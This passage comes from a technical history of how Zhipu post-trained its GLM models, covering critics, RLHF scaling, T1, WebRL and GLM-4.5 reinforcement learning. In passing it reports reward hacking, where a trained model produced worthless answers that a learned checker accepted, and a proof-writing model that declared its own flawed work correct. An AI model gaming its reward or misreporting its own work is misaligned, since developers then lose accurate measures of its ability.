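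An alternative is to reward a critic when another model solves the problem after reading its comments. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that this does little to teach a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. Depending on the exact reward, the critic either became too cautious and missed errors or became too aggressive and led the solver to change right answers. When they first rewarded the critic for correct verdicts and only then for useful comments, its accuracy on MATH reached 85.2 percent, against 67.6 percent after SFT alone. The solver, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, got 58.4 percent of the problems right with this critic's help and 45.7 percent without a critic. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026), a critic was rewarded for the solver's success, and after a few hundred training steps it increasingly wrote out the solution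 for the solver to follow. Math-Critique had no incentive to do this, because it learned from labels and the solver never saw its comments.

A critic rewarded only for the right score can still give false reasons for it. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to grade proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1 without a reference. Experts graded an initial set of proofs, and the critic's reward was one minus the distance between its score and theirs. To discourage the critic from citing flaws that weren't there, the team trained another model to check whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, then multiplied the critic's reward by this checker's rating. The checker's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. Math-Critique had no comparable check, which might have caught faults like its overlooked error at $x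 = 2$.

DeepSeek's system also came closer to working without annotators. For each new proof, the critic wrote many analyses, and the checker examined every flaw they reported. If the checker confirmed enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, that score became the label. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof was labelled correct. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds of training, though DeepSeek, like Zhipu, needed human experts to start the process. The resulting model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

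Repeated grading helps because a critic may miss a subtle error on one reading and find it on the next. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), a proof passes only if all eight independent readings accept it. If each reading has a 40 percent chance of finding a certain error, all eight will miss it only 1.7 percent of the time. However, good proofs also fail more often. If one reading wrongly rejects a sound proof 5 percent of the time, eight readings reject it 34 percent of the time. This trade-off is usually worthwhile for rejection sampling, since the solver can write more solutions, and it would have suited the hard problems on which Math-Critique's errors did the most harm.

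Models may be worse at judging their own mathematics than other models' work, which is a risk for a method like Self-Critique. Dekoninck and colleagues had four models judge one another's proofs, and three of them were least accurate on their own. OpenAI's o3 judged 76.9 percent of its own proofs correctly and between 84.8 and 87.8 percent of the others'. Each figure rests on only a few dozen proofs, but Shao and colleagues found a similar problem. Their proof-writing model tended to declare its own work correct even when a separate critic easily found flaws, until they rewarded it for honest self-assessment. Favouritism may not be the cause, since judges in *QEDBENCH* (2026) showed almost no preference for models of their own family once the analysis allowed for proof quality. General leniency was a much bigger problem. A simpler explanation is that a model which doesn't notice a mistake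 while writing is unlikely to notice it while reading. Math-Critique was exposed to this risk because the team rebuilt it from the latest version of the chat model after each round. The reference answers helped it catch wrong results, but were less help with bad reasoning that led to a right one.

High accuracy on a fixed test also doesn't guarantee that a critic will hold up when a model trains against it. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared ways of checking answers against a reference. Rule-based programs rejected about 14 percent of right answers because of how they were written, which supports Zhipu's reason for using a language model. Fine-tuning a language model for the task made it a more accurate checker, but during long reinforcement learning the model being trained learned to produce worthless answers that the checker accepted, so rewards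 rose while real performance fell. ChatGLM-Math had little opportunity to exploit its critic this way because it learned from fixed sets of graded answers, not a continuous stream of rewards. When Zhipu later turned to reinforcement learning for mathematics, it relied mainly on rewards that a program could check.

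## From preference scores to checkable answers (2024 to spring 2025)

By the spring of 2024, Zhipu had two ways of scoring an answer in training: the reward model in *ChatGLM-RLHF*, which matched annotators' preferences in 65 percent of test pairs, and Math-Critique, which was right about 90 percent of the time but needed an answer key. Over the next year, researchers at the company and at Tsinghua relied increasingly on rewards based on whether the answer was right. They did so partly because, in their own experiments, further training against learned scores soon stopped improving models at mathematics and code. They were also influenced by o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 and had trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering.

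### GLM-4 and All Tools

Zhipu put GLM-4 on sale on 16 January 2024 and upgraded it in May. GLM-4 was trained on about ten trillion tokens, ten times as many as the first ChatGLM-6B, and could handle 128,000 tokens at once. Post-training consisted mostly of SFT and RLHF. Besides *ChatGLM-RLHF* and Self-Critique, the techniques that Zeng and colleagues list include LongAlign, for following instructions about very long documents, and AgentTuning, which is SFT on recorded interactions between agents and their environments. They also list Self-Contrast, in which the model generates many bad answers itself so that preference training needs no human comparisons. The team doesn't report what each technique contributed to GLM-4. Its main lesson from four generations of pre-training was that the quality and diversity of data are crucial, though it had found no principle for choosing data.

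A second version, GLM-4 All Tools, could choose when to use a web browser, a Python interpreter, an image generator or user-supplied functions. If asked for the average growth rate of the world's population since 2000, it would search for the figures and then write a short program to calculate the rate. The team trained it further to plan such steps but doesn't describe the training data or the reward. With Python, it scored 63.6 on MATH, against 65.0 for the web version of GPT-4 with tools. With the browser, it scored 78.1 on a test of finding information, against GPT-4's 67.1.

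| | GLM-4, January 2024 | GLM-4, May 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.5 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 86.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 95.6 |
| MATH | 47.9 | 61.3 | 52.9 | 73.4 |
| HumanEval | 72.0 | 78.5 | 67.0 | 88.2 |
| AlignBench, overall | 7.66 | 8.00 | not given | 8.00 |

Between January and May, GLM-4 gained 13.4 points on MATH and only 1.8 on MMLU. Self-Critique probably helped, since Zeng and colleagues say they were using it to improve mathematics, but they had also changed the pre-training. GLM-4 and GPT-4 Turbo tied at 8.00 on AlignBench, although Zeng and colleagues write that GLM-4 outperformed GPT-4 Turbo. GLM-4 was ahead in writing and logic, and its largest deficit was in mathematics (7.89 against 8.32). By this measure, Zhipu had caught up with OpenAI on the qualities that preference training improves most easily but was still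 behind on problems with right answers.

### What more RLHF bought

In *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024), Hou, Du and colleagues trained more than 20 models to test whether RLHF keeps improving with more computing power, as pre-training does. Most runs started from a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 after SFT, and some used models with about 32 or 200 billion parameters. The data was about 40 percent general chat, 30 percent mathematics and 30 percent code.

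One reward model covered all three. For chat it learned from pairs of answers in the usual way. For mathematics and code it learned to estimate the probability $R$ that an answer was right, with the loss

$$L = -\big[c \log R + (1-c)\log(1-R)\big],$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. An estimate of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The reward model had therefore learned from checked answers. But once the chat model was in training, the reward model could only estimate whether each new answer was right, and nobody checked.

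The chat model wrote several answers to each prompt. The team subtracted the prompt's average score from each answer's score and divided by the standard deviation, which keeps rewards on the same scale for every prompt. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. Scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 become the same four numbers, so small differences that may be noise lead to updates as large as those from big differences.

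The table gives the results for PPO with the 9-billion-parameter chat model. GPQA contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The average also includes GSM8K and MMLU.

| Reward model | Answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | – | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 50.7 |
| 9 billion | 4 | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 52.3 |
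| 9 billion | 16 | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion | 4 | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 53.5 |
| 32 billion | 16 | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 53.6 |

With the larger reward model, using four times as many answers per prompt raised the average by 0.1 points. Replacing PPO with GRPO, a method that needs no value model, changed each average by at most 0.3 points. On a version of AlignBench without mathematics and logic, the smaller reward model gave better results than the larger one, and scores fell significantly with 16 answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues suspect that the larger reward model had fitted noise in people's choices. This is plausible because annotators' choices had been hard to predict in *ChatGLM-RLHF*.

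The team collected over 200,000 prompts, but training on more of them helped little. The reward kept rising, but scores on MATH and LiveCodeBench rose quickly at first and then barely moved. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that in another RLHF system, raising the share of newly collected prompts from 10 percent to 20 or 50 percent lowered performance.

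Larger chat models also gained less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain in reasoning fell from 4.4 percent for the 9-billion-parameter chat model to 1.9 percent for the 200-billion one. Some of this decline is expected, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes and a small reward model may not recognise those that remain. But the gains also shrank as chat models grew when the reward model had 200 billion parameters. This was discouraging for Zhipu, which was about to train much larger models.

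The reward model did improve with more data. In an experiment with 11,000 mathematics questions, adding new questions helped more than adding solutions to old ones. The team also tried grading each step of a solution. To label a step automatically, a program had a model continue from that point many times and counted how often it reached the right answer. Reward models trained this way were better at picking out correct solutions on MATH, but not consistently better in science or programming, where the team had no step labels.

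When the team used the reward model only to pick the best of several finished answers, scores rose much more than when it used the same reward model to train the chat model. The team could therefore use the reward model to find good answers that training failed to make more common. Hou and colleagues leave open whether inaccurate rewards or the training algorithm caused this. To find out, they would have needed a training run with rewards based on checking each answer, which they didn't do. They also don't say whether any of these models became a product.

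### T1, rewarded only for being right

A month later, Hou, Lv and colleagues (2025) did train models on checked answers in *T1*, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They found that rewarding correctness worked well and made it harder for the model to exploit the scorer, though they note that many researchers consider a trained reward model superior. A language model compared each answer with the known result, so the check wasn't entirely mechanical. The team had shortened the known results as far as possible to make the comparison easier.

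If every attempt at a problem fails, the model can't learn from a reward of 0 or 1, so most of T1 consists of ways to keep the model trying different approaches. The first is the SFT data, which covers about 12,000 problems. Several language models wrote right and wrong attempts at each problem. Another model explained the errors in the wrong attempts and verified the right ones, and a model then merged everything into one long solution that shows mistakes being noticed and corrected. Earlier training sets, including Zhipu's own for ChatGLM-Math, had kept only good solutions, so they contained few examples of recovering from an error.

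For reinforcement learning, the team used 30,000 public problems that the model solved at least once in 16 tries but less than 30 percent of the time. It then drew 64 answers to each problem, where most earlier work had used eight or fewer. A problem that the model solves once in 16 tries has a 40 percent chance of yielding a right answer in eight attempts and a 98 percent chance in 64. Each answer's reward $r_i$ counts relative to the average of the other $K-1$ answers:

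$$\bar r_i = r_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

If 4 of 64 answers are right, each right answer gets 0.95 and each wrong one gets −0.06. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the rare right answers and only weakly away from each wrong one.

The team also sampled at a higher temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities. If the model gives one token a 90 percent chance and another 10 percent, a temperature of 1.2 changes this to about 86 and 14. Over thousands of tokens, these small shifts lead to quite different solutions. On MATH500, a 500-problem sample of MATH, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 78.2 percent at a temperature of 0.9, 86.4 percent at 1.2 and 84.6 percent at 1.3. Runs at 1.0 or below often collapsed after a few steps. A bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probabilities, also encourages flatter probabilities.

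The KL penalty becomes a drawback if the aim is to change how a model reasons. T1's penalty had a weight of only 0.0002. An answer that had become twenty times as likely would lose 0.0006 points, compared with 0.3 at the more usual weight of 0.1. The reference version also moved. After each step $t$, the team updated its parameters to a weighted average of their old values and the current model's:

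$$\theta_{\text{ref}}(t) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{ref}}(t-1) + (1-\alpha)\,\theta(t).$$

The penalty thus limits how fast the model changes, and much less how far it can eventually go.

So much freedom can also produce bad answers, so those that repeated themselves, ran past the length limit or mixed languages received −1, a lower score than an ordinary wrong answer. Without this penalty, 16.3 percent of answers were too long after 120 steps, and accuracy on MATH500 fell to 76.4 percent. With it, 1.6 percent were too long and accuracy was 81.2 percent.

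The team applied the method to GLM-4-9B and two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. AIME, an American competition for school students, had 30 problems in 2024.

| | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-9B, ordinary chat version | 50.1 | 1.7 | 30.9 |
| after T1's SFT | 60.2 | 4.1 | 37.2 |
| after reinforcement learning | 65.8 | 9.2 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ordinary chat version | 78.9 | 13.7 | 45.5 |
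| after T1's SFT | 77.2 | 10.3 | 42.3 |
| after reinforcement learning | 87.4 | 30.5 | 48.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, ordinary chat version | 82.8 | 13.6 | 49.5 |
| after T1's SFT | 83.4 | 24.9 | 49.5 |
| after reinforcement learning | 92.4 | 50.6 | 56.1 |
| QwQ-32B-preview (Alibaba) | 90.6 | 50.0 | 58.2 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 85.5 | 44.6 | 72.3 |

Reinforcement learning doubled the largest model's AIME score and added 9 points on MATH500. *Does RLHF Scale?* had reported a gain of only 5 points on MATH in its best run, but the base models, the data and the amount of sampling were all different. The largest model's 0.6-point lead over QwQ on AIME is about a fifth of one problem. The team says it averaged 32 runs on AIME but also that it always chose the most likely token, which would make the runs nearly identical, so one of the two descriptions must be wrong. The model also improved on science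 questions, which were almost absent from training, but o1-preview still scored far higher on them.

The method needed a strong base model. Zhipu's own GLM-4-9B gained only 5.6 points on MATH500 from reinforcement learning and still solved fewer than one AIME problem in ten. Alibaba's Qwen probably did better because its pre-training included much more mathematics, so sampling could already produce right answers.

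Hou and colleagues also tested whether longer reasoning helps. They cut the largest model's solutions off at 10 percent of their length, 20 percent and so on, and had the base model give a final answer from each fragment. On AIME, accuracy rose from 24 to 50 percent as the fragments grew. The later parts of the solutions therefore helped, but longer fragments are also more likely to contain the finished answer, so this result isn't evidence that making a model think longer would help. A comparison between training stages is more informative. When the team raised the limit on reasoning length, the SFT model improved very little, while the fully trained model improved a lot.

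T1 was academic work on public problems, and only one of its nine authors gave Zhipu as an affiliation. Its code and models are public. Zhipu hasn't said it trained a product with T1's settings.

### WebRL, a curriculum made from failures

Web tasks are harder to check than mathematics. An agent may click and type ten times before anyone can tell whether it has ordered the right jacket, and few tasks come with a program that checks the result. WebArena, a set of working copies of websites including Reddit, GitLab and an online shop, has such programs. *WebRL* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used 165 WebArena tasks for testing and about 1,200 related tasks, with demonstrations, for training.

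That is too few tasks for long reinforcement learning, so the team used GPT-4o to write more. To score attempts at the new tasks, the team trained an 8-billion-parameter judge model on 12,200 attempts that WebArena's programs had already marked as successes or failures. The judge takes the task, the list of actions and the final page as input and outputs yes or no. It agreed with human labels on 79.4 percent of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 73 percent for GPT-4-based judges. WebRL's reward is therefore a learned estimate of a checkable fact, whether the agent completed the task. If the judge errs equally often on successes and failures, and the agent succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, about half of the attempts marked as successes are failures.

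After SFT on the demonstrations, training ran through eight phases, each with the same steps:

1. GPT-4o writes new tasks modelled on those the agent has failed.
2. The value model estimates the agent's chance of success on each task from the opening page, and the team keeps tasks between 0.05 and 0.75. GPT-4o removes those that the websites can't support.
3. The agent attempts 500 of the remaining tasks, and the judge marks the results.
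4. The agent trains on these attempts and on some of its earlier successes.
5. New successes go into the store of old ones, and new failures become models for the next phase's tasks.

Some new tasks are harder than the failed ones, and others are easier or more clearly worded. For example, a vague request for order quantities from a sales report led to a version that specified the report's yearly interval. The agent could complete that version, and practicing on it helped with the original.

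To decide how much credit each action deserves, WebRL averages two estimates. One is how much the action raised the value model's estimated chance of success, $V$, and the other compares the final result $r$ with what the value model expected. Leaving out a discount for distant rewards,

$$A_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(V_{t+1} - V_t\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(r - V_t\big).$$

Suppose a click raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. If the task succeeds, the click's advantage is 0.4. If a later mistake makes the task fail, the click's advantage is −0.1, compared with −0.4 if only the final result counted. A sensible action in a failed attempt therefore receives a much smaller penalty.

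The agent then learns by minimising

$$L = \left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} - A\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the action, $s$ the page with the actions so far, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the agent from the previous phase. With $\beta = 1$, the loss is zero when an action with an advantage of 0.4 has become 49 percent more likely, or one with −0.1 about 10 percent less likely. Pushing the probability further raises the loss again, so each phase has a built-in limit on change. DPO would need two different actions from the same page, which is hard to arrange because the agent can't easily rewind a website. PPO would need fresh attempts for every update, and these are slow.

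WebRL reuses actions only from successful old attempts, and only those to which the agent currently gives a probability between 0.5 and 0.95. This leaves out actions the agent has mastered and those still unfamiliar to it. In a one-phase test, this band gave a success rate of 31.5 percent, against 29.1 percent with all the old actions, a difference of four tasks. The store of old successes mattered more, since without it performance declined over the phases.

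| Success rate on the 165 test tasks | GLM-4-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before agent training | 6.1% | 4.8% | 12.7% |
| After SFT | 22.4% | 20.6% | 23.0% |
| DigiRL, an earlier method | 31.5% | 30.3% | not given |
| WebRL | 43.0% | 42.4% | 49.1% |

WebArena's own programs graded this test, so mistakes by the judge can't have inflated the scores. WebRL leads DigiRL by about 12 points with both smaller models, so chance is an unlikely explanation. DigiRL also trained for eight rounds, but on a fixed set of tasks, and adding WebRL's changing tasks improved it. GPT-4-Turbo scored 17.6 percent, but with a simple prompt and no training on these websites. The team trained and tested WebRL's agents on the same sites, so the results don't show how the agents would do elsewhere.

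WebRL has the clearest link to a product. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) describe in *AutoGLM* how they used it to train Zhipu's agent for browsers and Android phones, part of which the company released as a browser plugin. AutoGLM completed 55.2 percent of the same 165 tasks and 96.2 percent of restaurant bookings on the real OpenTable site. Besides reinforcement learning, AutoGLM benefits from splitting the work between a planner, which might decide to press the "Submit" button, and a second model that finds the button on the screen. This division alone raised a GPT-4 model's score from 18.8 to 36.4 percent.

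Later researchers simplified the training method. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained web agents on success or failure alone in *WebAgent-R1*, and *OpenWebRL* (2026) describes training on live websites. Both methods still begin with imitation, as WebRL did.

### The GLM-Z1 models

On 31 December 2024, Zhipu released GLM-Zero-Preview, its first reasoning model trained with what it called extended reinforcement learning. 302.AI, which sells access to the model, reported in *智谱发布推理模型GLM-Zero-Preview,数学、推理、编程三方面实测对比结果如何?* that GLM-Zero-Preview performed about as well as o1-preview on AIME 2024, MATH500 and LiveCodeBench. Zhipu released the GLM-Z1 family with open weights on 14 April 2025.

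The main model, GLM-Z1-32B, started from a new chat model, GLM-4-32B-0414, which was pre-trained on 15 trillion tokens, including a large amount of synthetic reasoning text. According to *GLM-4-0414 Model Series* (2025), Zhipu's page for the release, training began with a "cold start", which usually means a short round of SFT on worked reasoning. Reinforcement learning followed, with further training on mathematics, code and logic. T1 was trained in the same order, but Zhipu does not name the algorithm or give the number of problems, so the two methods may otherwise differ.

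Zhipu still used preferences in training, adding "general reinforcement learning based on pairwise ranking feedback" to improve the model's broader abilities. The press release, reproduced in Kalkine Media's *Z.ai Unveils New GLM Open-Source Models with World-Class Reasoning Performance*, uses the term "pairwise critic rewards" for this feedback, which suggests that a model made the comparisons.

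Another version, GLM-Z1-Rumination, searches the web while it reasons and writes long reports, such as a comparison of AI development in two cities. Such requests have no single correct answer. Zhipu's release page describes grading by known answers or by rubrics, lists of points a good response should cover. The model card, *GLM-Z1-32B-0414*, mentions "multiple rule-based rewards" instead. A rubric divides a question of taste into smaller questions that are easier to check, though someone still has to choose the points and judge whether the report covers them.

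Zhipu claimed that GLM-Z1-32B matched DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, on certain tasks. GLM-4-32B-0414, the chat model it was built on, had also been trained with reinforcement learning to follow instructions, write code and call functions. On the retail part of TAU-Bench, where a model uses tools to handle simulated customers' requests, GLM-4-32B-0414 scored 68.7, GPT-4o 62.8 and DeepSeek-R1 33.0. Skill at long reasoning evidently didn't guarantee skill with tools, and Zhipu's next models had to combine the two. Progress in mathematics was fast. T1's best model had solved 50.6 percent of the AIME 2024 problems in January 2025, and in August *GLM-4.5* (2025) reported 91.0 percent for Zhipu's new flagship.

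## GLM-4.5, specialist models merged into one (July 2025)

Zhipu wanted GLM-4.5 to handle long reasoning, tool use and ordinary conversation in a single model. The company released it with open weights on 28 July 2025, along with a smaller version, GLM-4.5-Air. The team first trained a separate model for each kind of work, then trained one model to imitate them all.

### The model and its specialists

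GLM-4.5 is Zhipu's first mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 160 small sub-networks called experts. A selector sends each token to eight of them, and a ninth, separate expert processes every token. The model has 355 billion parameters but uses only 32 billion for any one token, so it needs much less computation than an ordinary model of that size. The smaller GLM-4.5-Air has 106 billion parameters and uses 12 billion per token. Zhipu made GLM-4.5 narrower and deeper than DeepSeek-V3, with 89 mixture-of-experts layers instead of 58 and fewer experts in each, because deeper models had performed better at reasoning in its tests.

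Pre-training and a further stage of specialised training covered 23 trillion tokens. The later part included many synthetic agent sessions and worked reasoning from a model that the team doesn't name. The base model had therefore been trained on a good deal of long reasoning before post-training began.

Zhipu also uses "expert" in an unrelated sense, to mean a complete model that specialises in one kind of task. In the first stage of post-training, the team trained three specialists, for reasoning, agent work and general chat. It gave each one a small round of SFT on answers with long reasoning, then reinforcement learning in its own field. In the second stage, a form of distillation, the team fine-tuned the base model on millions of the specialists' answers.

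The team first filtered the answers, much as it had with Math-Critique for ChatGLM-Math. It removed repetitive, truncated and very short answers, checked those that had a known result, and scored answers to subjective questions with reward models. Attempts that used tools had to follow the correct format and end in the expected state. Dropping the half of the prompts with the shortest answers improved results in mathematics and science by 2 to 4 percent. Answer length was a rough measure of difficulty, and training was apparently better spent on harder questions. Training on four answers to each remaining prompt added another 1 to 2 percent.

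Some of the examples contained full reasoning and others contained only an answer, so that the merged model could reason at length or answer immediately. Alibaba's Qwen 3 had offered the same two modes in April 2025. According to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, most laboratories found such switchable models "quite the training headache".

Training the specialists separately lets each have its own rewards and its own limit on answer length, and a failed experiment with one doesn't damage the others. But the final model learns from finished answers and may copy a specialist's style better than its skill. *GLM-4.5* includes no scores for the specialists, so readers can't tell how much ability the merged model lost. It also gives only one score per test for the merged model, so readers can't tell how much worse it does when it answers without reasoning.

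### Learning from a group of attempts

For reinforcement learning, the team used GRPO, a group-wise optimization method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO replaces PPO's value model with the average reward of several attempts at the same problem.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average is 0.25. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each wrong attempt has one of 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The right attempts are rarer, so each counts three times as much. (T1's method, which compares each attempt with the average of the others, would multiply both numbers by 8/7.)

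The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, here 0.43, which gives +1.73 and −0.58. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this step because it changes how much questions count depending on their difficulty. In practice the choice seems to matter little. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) found similar performance with scaling within each group, across the whole batch, and not at all.

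For agent training, the team prints an objective without the division:

$$L_{\text{RL}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x)\big)\right], \qquad \bar r(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} r(x,y_i).$$

As it stands, this formula can't train anything. In the example, the sum is 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0, and the same happens in every group, whatever the rewards:

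$$\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x)\big) = K\bar r(x) - K\bar r(x) = 0.$$

An objective that always equals zero has no slope to follow. The missing factor is the likelihood of each attempt under the current model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_i) - \bar r(x)\big)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)\right].$$

The advantages still add up to zero, but each now multiplies a different log-probability, so training can raise the total by making right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. The log-probability is almost certainly missing only from the printed formula, not from the training program. Directly below the formula, the team explains that only tokens written by the model, not text returned by tools, count in the loss, which makes sense only if the objective contains token probabilities. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on the next major model, repeats the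 short formula and then prints a fuller one that includes the logarithm.

For reasoning, the team used GRPO without its KL penalty, a small change from T1, where the penalty was already very light. THUDM's *GLM-4.5 with 64xH100*, a public example of the settings, also sets the penalty's weight to zero. In that example, clipping takes effect once a token's probability has risen 28 percent in a good attempt or fallen 20 percent in a bad one. The higher limit on increases is a common way to keep a model from settling too early on a few answers. Zhipu may have used other values for the released model.

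### Problems of the right difficulty

If all eight attempts are right, the average is 1 and every advantage is 1 − 1 = 0. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is 0 − 0 = 0. In both cases the model learns nothing, although the attempts took just as much computing time. How often this happens depends on the model's chance of solving the problem and on the size of the group. If the attempts are independent, the chance that a group contains both right and wrong answers is as follows.

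| Chance of solving the problem | Mixed group of 8 | Mixed group of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 28% |
| 5% | 34% | 81% |
| 25% | 90% | over 99% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99% |
| 95% | 34% | 81% |
| 99% | 8% | 28% |

One remedy is to discard the useless groups and draw more. In THUDM's *GLM4-9B with 8xH100*, another example for Zhipu's training software, the program draws eight answers to each of 64 prompts and keeps only mixed groups, continuing until it has 32. This fills each training batch with useful examples but wastes the discarded answers. *Each Prompt Matters* (2025), on training a model of over a hundred billion parameters, instead describes widening the model's exploration, which cut the share of uniform groups by 17 percent. After further measures, about 5 percent of groups were still uniform.

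The GLM-4.5 team addressed this mainly with a two-stage curriculum. A fixed set of problems becomes less useful as the model improves, because the model gets more and more of them right on every attempt. The team began with moderately difficult problems and later switched to ones that the model had failed in all of eight attempts but had solved at least once in 512. On AIME 2024, the model that switched kept improving, while one that continued with moderately difficult problems levelled off.

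Problems that the model fails eight times out of eight can still produce groups with both right and wrong answers. A problem the model solves 5 percent of the time has a 66 percent chance of passing this filter, and a group of 32 answers (the size used for GLM-5's reasoning training) would be mixed about four times out of five. The first stage of training also makes some of the hard problems easier. But for problems with a true success rate near 1 in 512, even a group of 32 would contain a right answer only about 6 percent of the time.

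The second condition removes problems that may be impossible, including some with wrong answer keys. Some of these can remain because a model may occasionally give the same wrong answer as the key, and a filter for very hard problems tends to select such cases. The team therefore drew the second-stage problems only from a pool with verified answers.

The model that levelled off never received the hard problems. The other model may have gained from receiving them, regardless of when, and mixing them in from the start might have worked as well. A third run with that mixture would have separated the effect of the order from the effect of the problems.

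### Length, temperature, code and science

All the published comparisons, including the one for the curriculum, come from a smaller experimental model of unstated size. The team then applied what it had learned to GLM-4.5.

Earlier work on small models had started with a low limit on output length and raised it in stages, which saves computing time early on. The team found that a single stage with a limit of 64,000 tokens worked better. SFT had already taught the model to write answers that long, and training with lower limits made it unlearn this. Its answers became shorter and its scores fell, and the final stage at 64,000 tokens didn't fully reverse the decline.

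The result probably depends on the starting model, since a model that begins with short answers has no long reasoning to lose. An, Xie and colleagues, who published the POLARIS training recipe in 2025, found that raising the length limit during training worked on a small model but brought little improvement or even a decline in the stronger Qwen3. They still raised the limit in their own training, but only from 40,000 to 52,000 tokens, so most long solutions were not cut off even at the start.

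The GLM-4.5 team also took from POLARIS the idea of adjusting the sampling temperature. As a model improves, its probabilities concentrate on fewer solutions, so its attempts at a fixed temperature become more alike. When the average reward stopped rising, the team tested the model at several temperatures on problems kept out of training and chose the highest one that kept performance within 1 percent of the best result. If accuracy were 70.2 percent at a temperature of 1.0, 69.9 at 1.1, 69.6 at 1.2 and 67.5 at 1.3, the next phase would use 1.2. T1 had used a single temperature, while this rule adjusts it as the model changes, but the team published no curve showing how much the rule contributed.

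For code, the team switched to a token-weighted loss, which averages over all tokens at once, so every token with the same advantage counts equally. As *DAPO* (2025) explains, GRPO instead averages first within each answer and then across answers. If two wrong programs each have an advantage of −0.25, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, GRPO pushes each token of the short program by −0.0025 and each token of the long one by only −0.00025. The model can therefore reduce the penalty for a wrong answer by writing more. Among right answers, the same rule favours short ones.

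In the team's experiment, the token-weighted loss made training for code much faster. The team also credits it with discouraging overly simple and repetitive programs. This is consistent with how GRPO weights tokens, since it reinforces each token of a short program that passes the tests especially strongly. Khatri and colleagues compared the options on mathematics and got the best results with a third, which counts each prompt equally regardless of the length of its answers.

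In science, training only on a small set of expert-checked multiple-choice questions gave clearly better results on GPQA than training on a mixture of checked and unchecked material. Errors in the answer key can lead to wrong reasoning being rewarded. Guessing also adds noise. On a question with four options, a model that knows nothing gets two of eight attempts right on average, and those lucky attempts receive the same +0.75 as sound ones would. Some of the gain may come from practice with the format, because GPQA is also a multiple-choice test.

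Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to study how well such findings carry over to larger training runs, mostly with an 8-billion-parameter model, far smaller than the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5. When the training method was stable, they could predict the rest of a run well from its early part, including for a much larger mixture-of-experts model. But some methods that looked better in short runs fell behind in long ones. They also found that the order of the problems and the way the loss is averaged mainly affect how fast a model learns, with little effect on the level it finally reaches. Computing the model's output layer at higher numerical precision raised that level from an estimated 52 to 61 percent of problems solved.

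This supports the GLM-4.5 team's claim of faster training for code. It casts some doubt on the claim that the curriculum lets a model "consistently surpass its performance ceiling", though Khatri and colleagues did not test Zhipu's curriculum.

These scores from *GLM-4.5* show that the finished model did best in mathematics. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and the team used only those without images.

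| | GLM-4.5 | GLM-4.5-Air | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Qwen3-235B (July 2025) | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 91.0 | 89.4 | 89.3 | 94.1 | 90.3 |
| GPQA | 79.1 | 75.0 | 81.3 | 81.1 | 82.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 72.9 | 70.7 | 77.0 | 78.2 | 78.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.4 | 10.6 | 14.9 | 15.8 | 20.0 |

GLM-4.5 was level with o3 on AIME, where their 0.7-point difference is a fifth of one problem, and behind all three competitors on the other tests. Much of its mathematical ability clearly came from post-training. The base model scored 61.0 on MATH, almost 11 points below Qwen3's base model. After post-training, GLM-4.5 scored 98.2 on MATH500 and Qwen3 scored 98.0, although there may still be a gap that this test can't measure, because every strong model scores about 98 on it.

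### General reinforcement learning

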